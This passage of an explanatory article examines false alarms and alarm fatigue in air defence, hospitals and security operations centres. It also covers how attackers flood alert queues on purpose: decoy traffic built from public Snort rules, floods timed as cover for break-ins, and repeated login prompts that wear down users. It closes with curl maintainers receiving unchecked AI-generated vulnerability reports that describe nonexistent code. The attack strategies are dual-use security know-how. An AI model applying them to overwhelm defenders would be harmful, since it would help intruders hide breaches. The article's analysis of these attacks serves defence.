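| Vincennes, 1988 | Gun battle with Iranian boats | Iranian F-14 |
| Tornado, 2003 | War with Iraq | Anti-radiation missile |
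| F/A-18, 2003 | Iraqi ballistic missiles | Ballistic missile |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Houthi drones and cruise missiles | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Not known |

The Iranian pilots' account comes closest here to describing deliberate confusion, but even they claimed only to have carried out a bombing raid whose side effects helped them.

The cases cannot show how often overloaded crews make this mistake, because encounters attract attention only when a crew fires. More than 30 American warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, and their crews presumably identified friendly aircraft correctly many times under similar strain.

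These incidents suggest that a decoy may not need to resemble the real thing closely. The Airbus mistaken for an F-14 was much larger and was climbing in a civilian corridor. The false missile in Iraq did not correspond to any object. In each case where the crew's belief is known, the crew thought it saw a threat it had reason to expect. An attacker who has just fired several real cruise missiles may therefore succeed with a less realistic decoy, since the crew already expects another missile and has less time to check.

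After two mistaken shootdowns in Iraq, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without permission, a restriction that no Iraqi weapon had forced on them. If Iraq had still had missiles to launch, the crews would have needed permission to intercept them and often would not have had time to get it. An enemy could try to provoke the same restriction by sending objects that are easy to confuse with friendly aircraft and waiting for the defenders to make a mistake.

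## What constant false alarms do to the people who read them

A Patriot crew in Iraq could wait a month without engaging anything. Intensive-care nurses and security analysts, by contrast, face hundreds or thousands of alarms a day, and almost none need action. They call the result alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

"Attention exhaustion" covers at least four effects. Attention declines during a long watch. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They stop trusting an alarm that has often been wrong. And there may be more alarms than anyone has time to read. A rest break may restore an analyst's attention, but it leaves a team with 10,000 unread alarms less time to read them.

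### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a similarly tedious test, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for about two hours and reported the double steps. They missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

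*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay attention did not. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes in a watcher over time. A person, like a detector, has a threshold and a ROC curve. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that watchers raise their threshold as time passes. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague concluded that watchers get worse at telling targets from non-targets, which would lower the whole curve.

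The watcher may also stop looking for a while. People report nothing while daydreaming, so their hits and false alarms both fall. Averaged over a whole watch, their results look like a higher threshold and a lower curve. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for a lower curve, partly because people in many of these experiments gave very few false alarms.

The clock test resembles a Patriot crew's long idle watch more than an analyst's day. Analysts open one alarm after another and decide how to handle each one, so Mackworth's percentages may not apply to them.

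### Misses when targets are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Wolfe's group argued that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the first claim with eye-tracking data showing that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

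In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were slips of the hand. They asked 20 young adults to find tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
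| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the differences between the three rows were no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Their participants took less than three seconds per image, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained radiologists' mistakes.

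Later evidence suggests that experts miss some cancers because cancer is rare in ordinary screening. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had expert mammographers read the same cancers under ordinary clinical conditions and in a test where cancer was common. The experts missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Hasty key presses are unlikely to explain the difference.

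*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by a large amount, about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets apart did not reliably change. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that journals published striking results more readily. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

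Raising the threshold makes sense if the only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, because a doubtful shape is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare. It's a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

Feedback after every answer makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. The kind of feedback that kept Mackworth's watchers alert could therefore make a searcher more likely to miss a rare target. Security analysts seldom learn whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect on them. But feedback isn't essential to the shift, since Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found it.

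Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, while real attacks are often much rarer. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

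### Distrust after false alarms

The cry-wolf effect depends on how reliable people believe an alarm to be. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students worked on a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability sounded. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true, a behavior called probability matching. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites several later experiments in which people told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it about that often.

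Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for an operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and the operator answers 25 at random, they will answer only about six of the true ones.

People respond differently to unreliable alarms when they can check them. In experiments by Nina Gérard and Dietrich Manzey, operators who knew that a system was unreliable investigated its alarms more often. In other experiments, operators responded more slowly because checking takes time. When people have too little information to check an alarm, they tend to obey every alarm or ignore them all. Distrust is therefore most likely to make people miss real threats where checking is impossible or difficult, and elsewhere it mainly causes delay.

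In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), newly installed software detected the malware and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. The staff may also have been too busy, and the outcome alone can't show which.

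### Alarms at the hospital bedside

Hospitals have some of the most detailed measurements of alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors at the 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

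Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false, a figure that does not apply to all 2.5 million alarms. The proportion ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms examined. That patient's heart signal was weak at most electrodes, and the software undercounted the beats even though one electrode picked them up well.

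Many of the true alarms were not useful either. The monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device was correcting the problem. Only 12 of the 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Another patient's heart was beating 130 to 135 times a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and that monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

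Later counts are also high but hard to compare. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that classed about 71% of alarms as valid and 15% as false. "Valid" usually means that the monitor correctly detected the patient's condition, whether or not anybody needed to act, so these figures may not conflict with Drew's 88.8%.

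Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, distinguished valid alarms from those that needed action. On an ordinary ward of a children's hospital in Philadelphia, 39% of alarms were valid but only 1% needed action. In intensive care, 76% were valid and 13% needed action. The team filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and measured how long they took to check a patient after a potentially serious alarm when nobody was in the room. The table shows the response times estimated by their statistical model.

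| Alarms from that patient needing no action, previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Both of the busier groups differed significantly from the quietest, but not from each other. On the ward, the median response time was slightly shorter after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The difference was in the slowest tenth of responses, which took over an hour after 80 or more alarms and over 25 minutes after fewer than 30.

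The study was too small to adjust for workload. A very ill child may set off more alarms and also leave the nurse less time to answer them, so the results can't separate distrust from lack of time.

Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses at the same hospital for 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses took 10.4 minutes or longer to respond to half of all the alarms, but reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. They may have known which children were in danger, or recognised the more serious alarms, so much of the slowness could be good judgement about which alarms can wait. The nurses also responded more slowly late in the working day, as research on vigilance would predict.

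Researchers still know little about how alarms affect nurses, despite the attention alarm fatigue receives. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026) found only 13 suitable studies to review.

### What a security centre's alarms were about

Security teams rarely publish their alarm records, but the team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois gave researchers 115.6 million network alarms from 2018 to 2022. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports that the team received an average of about 134,000 alarms a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The earlier figure includes an exceptional wave of scanning by a botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

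For the later period, the researchers worked out what had caused the alarms.

| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity, correctly detected | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The widely quoted 0.01% comes from three attacks. One set off 1,101 alarms, another 12, and the third only one. The same number of attacks could have produced a very different percentage if an intruder had been noisier or quieter.

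In almost half of the alarms, the software had correctly detected activity that was harmless. About 2.7 million came from security companies the centre had hired to test its defences, and 2.6 million from problems such as failures in its own logging. Yang and colleagues flagged an alarm as harmless only when the evidence was clear, so the true share may be higher.

Analysts had already described such alarms, which they call benign triggers, to Alahmadi and colleagues. The title of their paper comes from one analyst, who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". In the accompanying survey of 20 practitioners, one reported that 1 alarm in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

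The researchers asked 21 practitioners from seven security centres what they meant by a false positive and found two meanings. One is a false alarm, where no security event has taken place. For example, one company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data. The other is a benign trigger, a correct alarm about something the organisation has decided to accept, such as an old version of Java that it can't yet replace.

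Better detection rules would help with the furniture alarm but not the Java one, because the detector is already right about Java. To dismiss that alarm, an analyst has to know something about the organisation. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them or the networking team, who sat next to them, about the tool.

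The distinction may also explain why practitioners in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a serious problem, though researchers did. The practitioners may not have blamed the software for benign triggers. But an alarm about Java takes time to dismiss even when the analyst fully trusts the tool.

### More alarms than working hours

Lack of time needs no psychological explanation. It is saturation, with each analyst acting as a channel.

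From late 2020 the Illinois centre blocked some suspicious traffic automatically, which dealt with 45% of its alarms. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At Erbacher's rate of twelve an hour, reading them all would take more than 140 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Even at 20 seconds each, it would take nearly ten analysts, so the team must have grouped alarms or left many unread. Intensive-care nurses spend about 35% of their working time responding to alarms, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*.

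The centre's records of successful attacks since 2002 also suggest that staffing matters. Of the roughly 90 attacks with a recorded hour, more began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most of them during working hours, especially between eight and ten in the morning. It made the most discoveries on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. The centre runs around the clock, with fewer people at night. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers deliberately chose times outside working hours, and some may have been in another time zone. Tiredness at night could also delay discovery, so the records are only indirect evidence that the team is short of time.

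Alarms from a real attack can go unanswered for hours. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. The break-in set off no alarm, but two minutes later the server began scanning other computers, which set off the first alarms. The attack produced 1,101 alarms over the next three and a half hours. An analyst recognised the intrusion and cut the server off at 7:11. The centre recorded 17,839 alarms that day.

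### Layman and Roden's experiment

In 2019 Lucas Layman and William Roden ran one of the few controlled tests of how false alarms affect security work. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two computer-security courses.

Each volunteer played a junior analyst who had to decide which alarms to escalate to a senior colleague. Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. A login from Seattle and another from Moscow less than two hours later might mean that someone had stolen the password, or that the user had connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make someone appear to be elsewhere. Roden and Layman derived the alarms from real ones at the university (*Cry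 Wolf*, 2020).

The volunteers had a guide with typical travel times and advice on judging each case. They did not know how reliable the alarms were and received no feedback during the main task. Each judged 50 alarms, plus two included to check whether they were reading the instructions. One person failed that check, leaving 51 people in the analysis.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false | Significant difference? |
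|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 26 | – |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 | – |
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% | No (p = 0.098) |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The percentages in the column headings are the share of alarms that were false, though Layman and Roden call this the false-alarm rate. They use "sensitivity" for the share of true alarms that the volunteers escalated, or their hit rate.

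Precision fell sharply mostly because the 86% group had far more false alarms to judge. Its volunteers were no worse at recognising them. The group averages imply that they wrongly escalated about 23% of the false alarms they saw, compared with about 28% in the 50% group. If the 50% group had judged seven true alarms and 43 false ones at its own error rates, it would have escalated about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones. That is a precision of 31%, close to what the 86% group achieved.

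The extra time is harder to dismiss. People who saw few true alarms may have taken longer to learn what one looked like. An earlier experiment by Varun Dutt and colleagues supports this explanation. People who had trained on a set of alarms that was 52% real later found more of the threats, and raised fewer false alarms, than people whose set was 12% real. But false alarms may also take longer to judge than true ones, and Layman and Roden did not compare the two.

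The result for missed attacks is inconclusive. The median hit rate was slightly higher in the 86% group, but the mean was lower, at 69% compared with 78%. Each person in that group saw only seven true alarms, so one miss changed their hit rate by 14 percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

Most of the volunteers were not working analysts, but the two groups are somewhat comparable, because many centres have novices sort alarms and real analysts also get little feedback. However, everyone in the experiment finished within an hour, saw only one type of alarm and had nothing else to do. The experiment therefore left out most of the conditions in which long watches and lack of time would matter, and the volunteers had no past experience with the system that might have made them distrust it.

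### Whether more false alarms mean more missed attacks

Security companies and researchers often say that more false alarms mean more missed attacks. This can't always be true, because a defence misses attacks in two ways. The detector may not flag an attack, or people may not act when it does. If *h* is the detector's hit rate and *r* is the share of true alarms that people read and recognise, then

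share of attacks caught = *h* × *r*

Suppose a detector flags 70% of attacks and the team recognises 95% of the true alarms. Together they catch 66.5% of attacks. The team then lowers the detector's threshold so it flags 90% of attacks, but this also raises many more false alarms. If the extra work means the team recognises only 85% of the true alarms, the defence still catches 76.5% of attacks. It does worse than before only if the team recognises fewer than about 74% of them.

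The evidence on how quickly *r* falls is mixed. Layman and Roden found no significant drop between 50% and 86% false alarms. In a 2018 experiment, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found that people missed more fraudulent emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Many security centres are at or above that level, so they can take little reassurance from an experiment that stops at 86%. The nurses in Philadelphia reached the critical patients quickly even though more than 99% of alarms needed no action, but nurses can look at the patient, while an analyst may have only a few lines of data.

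Fear of missing something can also lead people to escalate too much. One of Layman and Roden's volunteers admitted escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Alahmadi and colleagues heard the same about analysts who monitor other companies' networks and worry about looking incompetent. Escalating so much protects *r* at the first stage but passes the false alarms on to somebody else.

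The number of alarms a team can read is a firmer limit. Once alarms exceed it, extra false ones can crowd out true ones, as the decoys did in the worked example. Until then, extra false alarms may only take up time. An attacker who causes a flood on purpose would want to push the team past that limit.

In Illinois, too few alarms were also a problem. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alarm. Account owners noticed two of these, and people or tools outside the network-monitoring system found the others. In one of the four, an intruder had used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The team then wrote new rules to detect mining. These gave it more alarms to read, but one of the rules later caught somebody mining bitcoin from an internal account.

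## Flooding an alarm queue on purpose

In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that had not yet been released. Stick sent harmless network traffic that intrusion-detection software would mistake for attacks. Another program, Snot, did much the same. A person reading the software's alarms may miss a real attack among the false ones. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) describes how an attacker can use a flood of false alarms to hide a real break-in. A harmless attack launched to hide a real one is a feint.

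### Why public rules invite a flood

Stick and Snot generated traffic from the rules of Snort, a free detector that compares network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Each rule describes the features of one attack, such as the traffic's destination and a particular sequence of bytes. Any traffic with those features sets off an alarm, even if it is harmless. Since the rules are public, a program can read them and produce matching traffic.

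Someone who wants to trigger Snort can read its published rules and test decoys on a private copy, whereas the designer of a missile decoy has to guess how the defence's sensors will respond. In the worked example at the start, each decoy event had a one-in-two chance of raising an alarm. With published rules, a decoy can be almost certain to raise one, and each takes almost no resources to produce.

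Keeping the rules secret would make this harder, but it would also stop outsiders from checking and improving them, and an attacker could still learn a lot by experimenting with the software.

A flood can do damage in three ways. It can fill the sensor's storage so that the sensor stops recording. It can produce alarms faster than the sensor can write them down, so that the sensor loses some or fails. Or it can keep the analyst from finding the real alarms among the false ones. Tedesco and Aickelin found that Snort made the second problem worse by writing to disk more often than it needed to. The oversight is understandable, because engineers usually speed up what happens most, and alarms are supposed to be rare.

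Snort's developers responded in version 1.8 by making the software track connections. Most internet traffic begins with an exchange of messages that sets up a connection between two computers. Stick could send traffic without this exchange. The new version ignored traffic that did not belong to an established connection, so an outside attacker needed at least three messages instead of one, and a computer on the defended network that would answer.

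This is the same idea as judging a warhead by its mass, since a real connection is harder to fake than a sequence of bytes. But some real attacks consist of a single message, and some kinds of traffic never set up a connection, so the detector still has to raise alarms about traffic without one.

### What throttling keeps and what it loses

Another defence is to limit how many alarms reach the analyst. Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a token bucket, a method network engineers had long used to control traffic. Each alarm needs a token to get through. New tokens arrive at a fixed rate, and the bucket holds a limited number. It fills up in quiet periods, so a short burst of alarms passes untouched. In a flood the tokens run out, and alarms then get through only as fast as new tokens arrive.

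The simplest version discards the surplus alarms. A less drastic one keeps the first surplus alarm and counts the ones that follow. When the next token arrives, the software releases a single entry showing that the alarm was repeated, for example, 4,000 times. The analyst sees the start of the flood in full and then a series of slightly delayed summaries. Merging the alarms loses the individual times and any other details that differ between the alarms, unless the software stores them separately so that the analyst can expand the entry.

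Tedesco and Aickelin tested the method on a recorded flood that sent 587,482 network packets in 80 seconds. Their filter allowed an initial burst of ten alarms of the type being flooded, then one a second.

| | No throttling | Throttling |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms recorded | 300,299 | 109 |
| Data stored | 472 megabytes | 0.17 megabytes |

They calculate that storing the time of every merged alarm would raise the second figure only to about 0.75 megabytes. At Erbacher's rate of twelve alarms an hour, an analyst would still need nine hours to read 109 alarms one by one. But most of the alarms concerned the same flood, so the analyst could dismiss them together.

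Throttling can suppress a real alarm along with the false ones. Suppose a flood produces 1,000 alarms a second, and a real attack triggers the same rule. If one token arrives each second, the real alarm has about one chance in 1,000 of getting its own entry. Otherwise it is only counted among those "repeated 999 times". Tedesco and Aickelin acknowledge that throttling can drop important alarms and so help an attacker hide.

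Giving every rule its own bucket protects a real alarm as long as the attacker floods a different rule. However, Stick and Snot could draw on the whole rule set. The tests used about 1,600 rules, so buckets that each release one alarm a second could together let through about 1,600 a second. A single bucket for all the rules would limit the total, but any flood would use up the tokens that the real alarm needs.

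Tedesco and Aickelin's 2008 solution uses an attack graph, a map of the weaknesses on a network and of how breaking into one machine could lead to the next. Each combination of weakness, source and target gets its own bucket of tokens, so a flood aimed at one server doesn't use up the tokens for an attack on another. In a test on what appears to be the same recording, this reduced 300,741 alarms to 696.

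That is more than the simple filter let through, because the software protects more kinds of alarm. The map also has to be complete, and the software falls back on one bucket per rule for attacks that aren't on it. Tedesco and Aickelin admit in a companion paper, *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008), that it is unrealistic to treat merged alarms as identical. They also note that the recording contained no multi-stage attack. The tests therefore measured how much throttling shrinks a flood, but not whether the alarms from a real break-in would survive the throttling.

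Throttling does at least stop when the flood stops, whereas a permanent exclusion written into a rule stays there.

### Informational denial of service

Even a throttled queue may hold more alarms than an analyst can finish. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, by Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu of New York University (2021), models what happens then. It compares the problem to an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which sends a computer so many requests that it can't serve its real users. An informational denial-of-service attack overloads a person's attention in the same way.

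In the model, feints and real attacks arrive one after another, and each raises one alarm. The alarm carries a label, such as which part of the system it concerns and how serious it looks, but the label does not show whether the attack is real. An operator has to inspect the alarm for some time to find out. If a new alarm appears before the inspection is finished, the operator may switch to it and leave the old one unresolved. The operator also becomes less efficient as new alarms pile up.

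The proposed remedy is to make some alarms less noticeable, for example by showing them in a pale colour or without sound. After the operator starts on one alarm, the software plays down the next few so that the operator can finish it. In *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), the fuller version of the model, the software learns from the operator's results how many alarms to play down for each label.

Huang and Zhu define the attentional deficiency level as the probability that an inspection ends without a complete response, meaning that the operator neither dismisses the alarm as a feint nor passes it on as a real attack. They derive it for an operator who switches to every new alarm that is visible. Suppose alarms arrive at random at an average rate *β*, an inspection takes time *d*, the software hides *m* alarms after each one it shows, and an operator with enough time can settle an alarm with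 probability *p*. Then

attentional deficiency = 1 − *p* × exp(−*βd*) × (1 + *βd* + (*βd*)²/2! + … + (*βd*)^*m*/*m*!)

The expression after *p* is the probability that at most *m* new alarms arrive before the inspection ends. If more than *m* arrive, the operator sees one and switches to it.

Huang and Zhu's main result is that the deficiency and the overall risk both rise with the product *βd*. An attacker who doubles the number of alarms therefore cancels out the benefit of a tool that halves the time each alarm takes.

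For example, suppose an alarm arrives every 10 seconds on average, each inspection takes 20 seconds, and the operator can settle 90% of alarms given enough time.

| Alarms hidden after each one shown | Inspections left incomplete | Alarms settled out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12 |
| 1 | 63% | 18 |
| 2 | 39% | 20 |
| 3 | 23% | 19 |
| 4 | 15% | 17 |

Hiding two out of three alarms lets the operator settle more alarms in total, because fewer inspections are wasted. Hiding more than that makes inspections even more reliable but leaves too few of them. Even at the best setting, four out of five alarms remain unsettled.

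How many alarms to hide also depends on the penalty for leaving one unresolved. In their first paper, Huang and Zhu found that when this penalty was similar to the benefit of a correct decision, hiding a few alarms reduced the risk and hiding many raised it. When the penalty was much higher, the operator did better to look briefly at as many alarms as possible.

### What the simulation leaves out

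Huang and Zhu tested RADAMS on a simulated control room where alarms arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average and inspections took up to about 20 seconds. An unsettled alarm cost $300, and recognising a real attack saved $100 or $500 depending on its target. The software could hide up to three alarms at a time.

For serious-looking alarms from physical equipment, hiding alarms reduced the expected long-run cost by 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221. The reduction was about 16% for the other three categories. In every category, the software did best by hiding three alarms, the maximum allowed, so the simulation doesn't show whether hiding more would have helped.

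RADAMS lost its benefit in the kind of attack that Stick was built for. The risk was equally high with and without it when more than 80% of the attacks were feints and each feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack.

Huang and Zhu's simulation had no human participants, so it can show that the method works if operators behave as assumed, but not whether real operators behave that way. Huang and Zhu chose the inspection times and costs using earlier publications and estimates. They based the effect of stress on the Yerkes–Dodson law, the idea that people perform best under moderate pressure, which goes back to experiments on mice in 1908.

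RADAMS makes the especially generous assumption that operators either classify an alarm correctly or leave it open, so they never dismiss a real attack as a feint. This leaves out the cry-wolf effect, a large part of what an attacker would hope for. The model also assumes that the number of feints doesn't affect how long an inspection needs. In Layman and Roden's experiment, people took longer over the same number of alarms when more of them were false. If a flood raises both *β* and *d*, the deficiency will grow faster than the model predicts.

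The simulated attacker also does not learn which alarms the software hides. A real attacker who learned this could try to place an attack among the hidden alarms.

### When the attacker knows which alarms get read

A team that always reads its queue from the top and never reaches the bottom predictably leaves low-priority alarms unread, so an attacker can choose methods that set off only those alarms.

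Suppose a team receives 100 alarms of type A and 100 of type B, but can check only 100 in total. A successful attack that triggers a type A alarm costs $10 million, and one that triggers a type B alarm costs $5 million. If the team always checks type A, the attacker uses B, is never caught and does $5 million of damage. If the team checks half of each at random, the attacker uses A, succeeds half the time and again does $5 million of damage on average. The best plan is to check two-thirds of the As and one-third of the Bs at random, which limits the expected damage to about $3.3 million whichever method the attacker chooses.

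Now the attacker adds 100 feints of type A. The team's best plan is to spend all its checks on type A, which catches half of the type A attacks and none of the type B attacks. The expected damage returns to $5 million. Choosing at random removes the predictable gap but doesn't give the team more time.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) works out such plans for a more realistic case. The attacker sees every unread alarm and knows the probability that the team will check each type, but not which alarms the team will pick this time. An attack succeeds if the team checks none of the alarms it caused.

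The method searches for a good plan by letting two learning programs play against each other. It starts with a few simple plans for each side and finds the best mixture of them. It then trains each side to beat the other's mixture, adds the new plans and repeats the process.

Researchers tested the learned plan on recorded traffic with seven kinds of attack. They multiplied the false alarms from ordinary activity on a ten-computer network by 100, which gave about 92,000 every half-hour. The plan did 50% better than spreading checks evenly over the alarm types, which in turn did much better than following the priorities built into the detector, Suricata. The plan did only about 5% worse when it relied on a wrong estimate of the attacker's resources.

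In one set of tests, the team could check 1,000 alarms per half-hour. At Erbacher's rate, that would take more than 160 analysts, so the result better suits quick or automated checks. The attacker also chose only among real attacks, while ordinary users produced the false alarms, so the experiment did not test a plan against a deliberate flood of decoys.

Assuming that the attacker knows everything does little harm when the defence only has to choose which alarm to read next, but can do more when it responds by shutting something down. Tong and colleagues argue that a less informed attacker can only make things easier for the defender, which is true in their game, where whatever one side loses the other gains. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) reports that a simulated defence built to stop an all-powerful attacker reacts very aggressively, and legitimate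 users lose access to the system more often than necessary.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses a game to model people who might misuse their access to sensitive databases, but who may decide not to if the chance of being caught is high enough. Random checks can therefore deter misuse as well as detect it. They are less likely to deter an attacker in another country who has little to lose by being noticed.

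### Floods used as cover

Real cases show that criminals do use floods as a distraction, but intent is often hard to prove.

In April 2011 intruders stole data on about 77 million accounts from Sony's PlayStation Network. Sony told a committee of the US House of Representatives that its security staff had been busy with denial-of-service attacks at the time, and that this was one reason they did not notice the theft sooner. It added that it might never know whether the people behind those attacks were working with the thief or had provided cover unknowingly. Sony had an interest in saying that its staff were distracted, because it was explaining a serious breach.

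The link is stronger in a case reported by the security journalist Brian Krebs. On Christmas Eve 2012, thieves took more than $900,000 from a California construction company's account while a denial-of-service attack hit its bank's website. The attack's timing and target are consistent with a deliberate distraction but don't prove it was one.

Criminals have also flooded the victim directly. In 2010 the FBI warned that thieves were tying up people's telephones with constant calls so that banks could not reach them to check suspicious transfers. A dentist in Florida lost about $400,000 this way. With email, the thief buries the bank's or shop's notice under thousands of unwanted messages. The account holder, like an analyst with a full queue, has to find the one real alarm, but has no tools for sorting the messages. In 2024 security companies described a variation in which the flood was a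 pretext rather than a way to hide a notice. Criminals flooded an employee's inbox, then telephoned, pretending to be the company's technical support and offering to fix the problem.

Attackers can use repeated login prompts to wear somebody down. Many companies ask employees to approve each login on their phones, so an attacker with a stolen password can trigger one request after another. Uber reported that this happened to one of its contractors in September 2022. The contractor refused several requests before accepting one, which let the attacker in. Missing 1% of alarms is a good result for an analyst, but the same error rate is risky here because someone who wrongly approves 1% of prompts has a 63% chance of approving at least one in a series of 100. Some login systems now make the user copy a number from the login screen, which makes it much harder to approve a request by reflex.

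The evidence that attackers meant to overload people's attention is strongest for floods of login prompts, because attackers use the flood itself to get in. It is weakest for denial-of-service attacks, which are common enough that some will coincide with a break-in by chance.

None of this shows how often attackers use floods as cover. The known cases may be an undercount, because a fully successful distraction may never be discovered. Companies may also mistake a coincidence for a deliberate distraction, which would inflate the count. In surveys published by security vendors, many businesses said they suspected that a flood was cover for something else, but these surveys measure only suspicion, and the vendors sell protection against such attacks.

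### False bug reports and the curl project

Maintainers of free software have recently faced a flood of security reports that resembles deliberate flooding but usually has a different motive. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, leads the small team that maintains it. Anyone can report a security flaw, and until early 2026 the project paid bounties for valid reports.

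During 2025 the team received more and more reports that people had generated with AI and apparently not checked. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one of them. The faulty function it described did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the record of a debugging session was invented. Like a good decoy, such a report resembles a real one, and it takes an expert to dismiss it.

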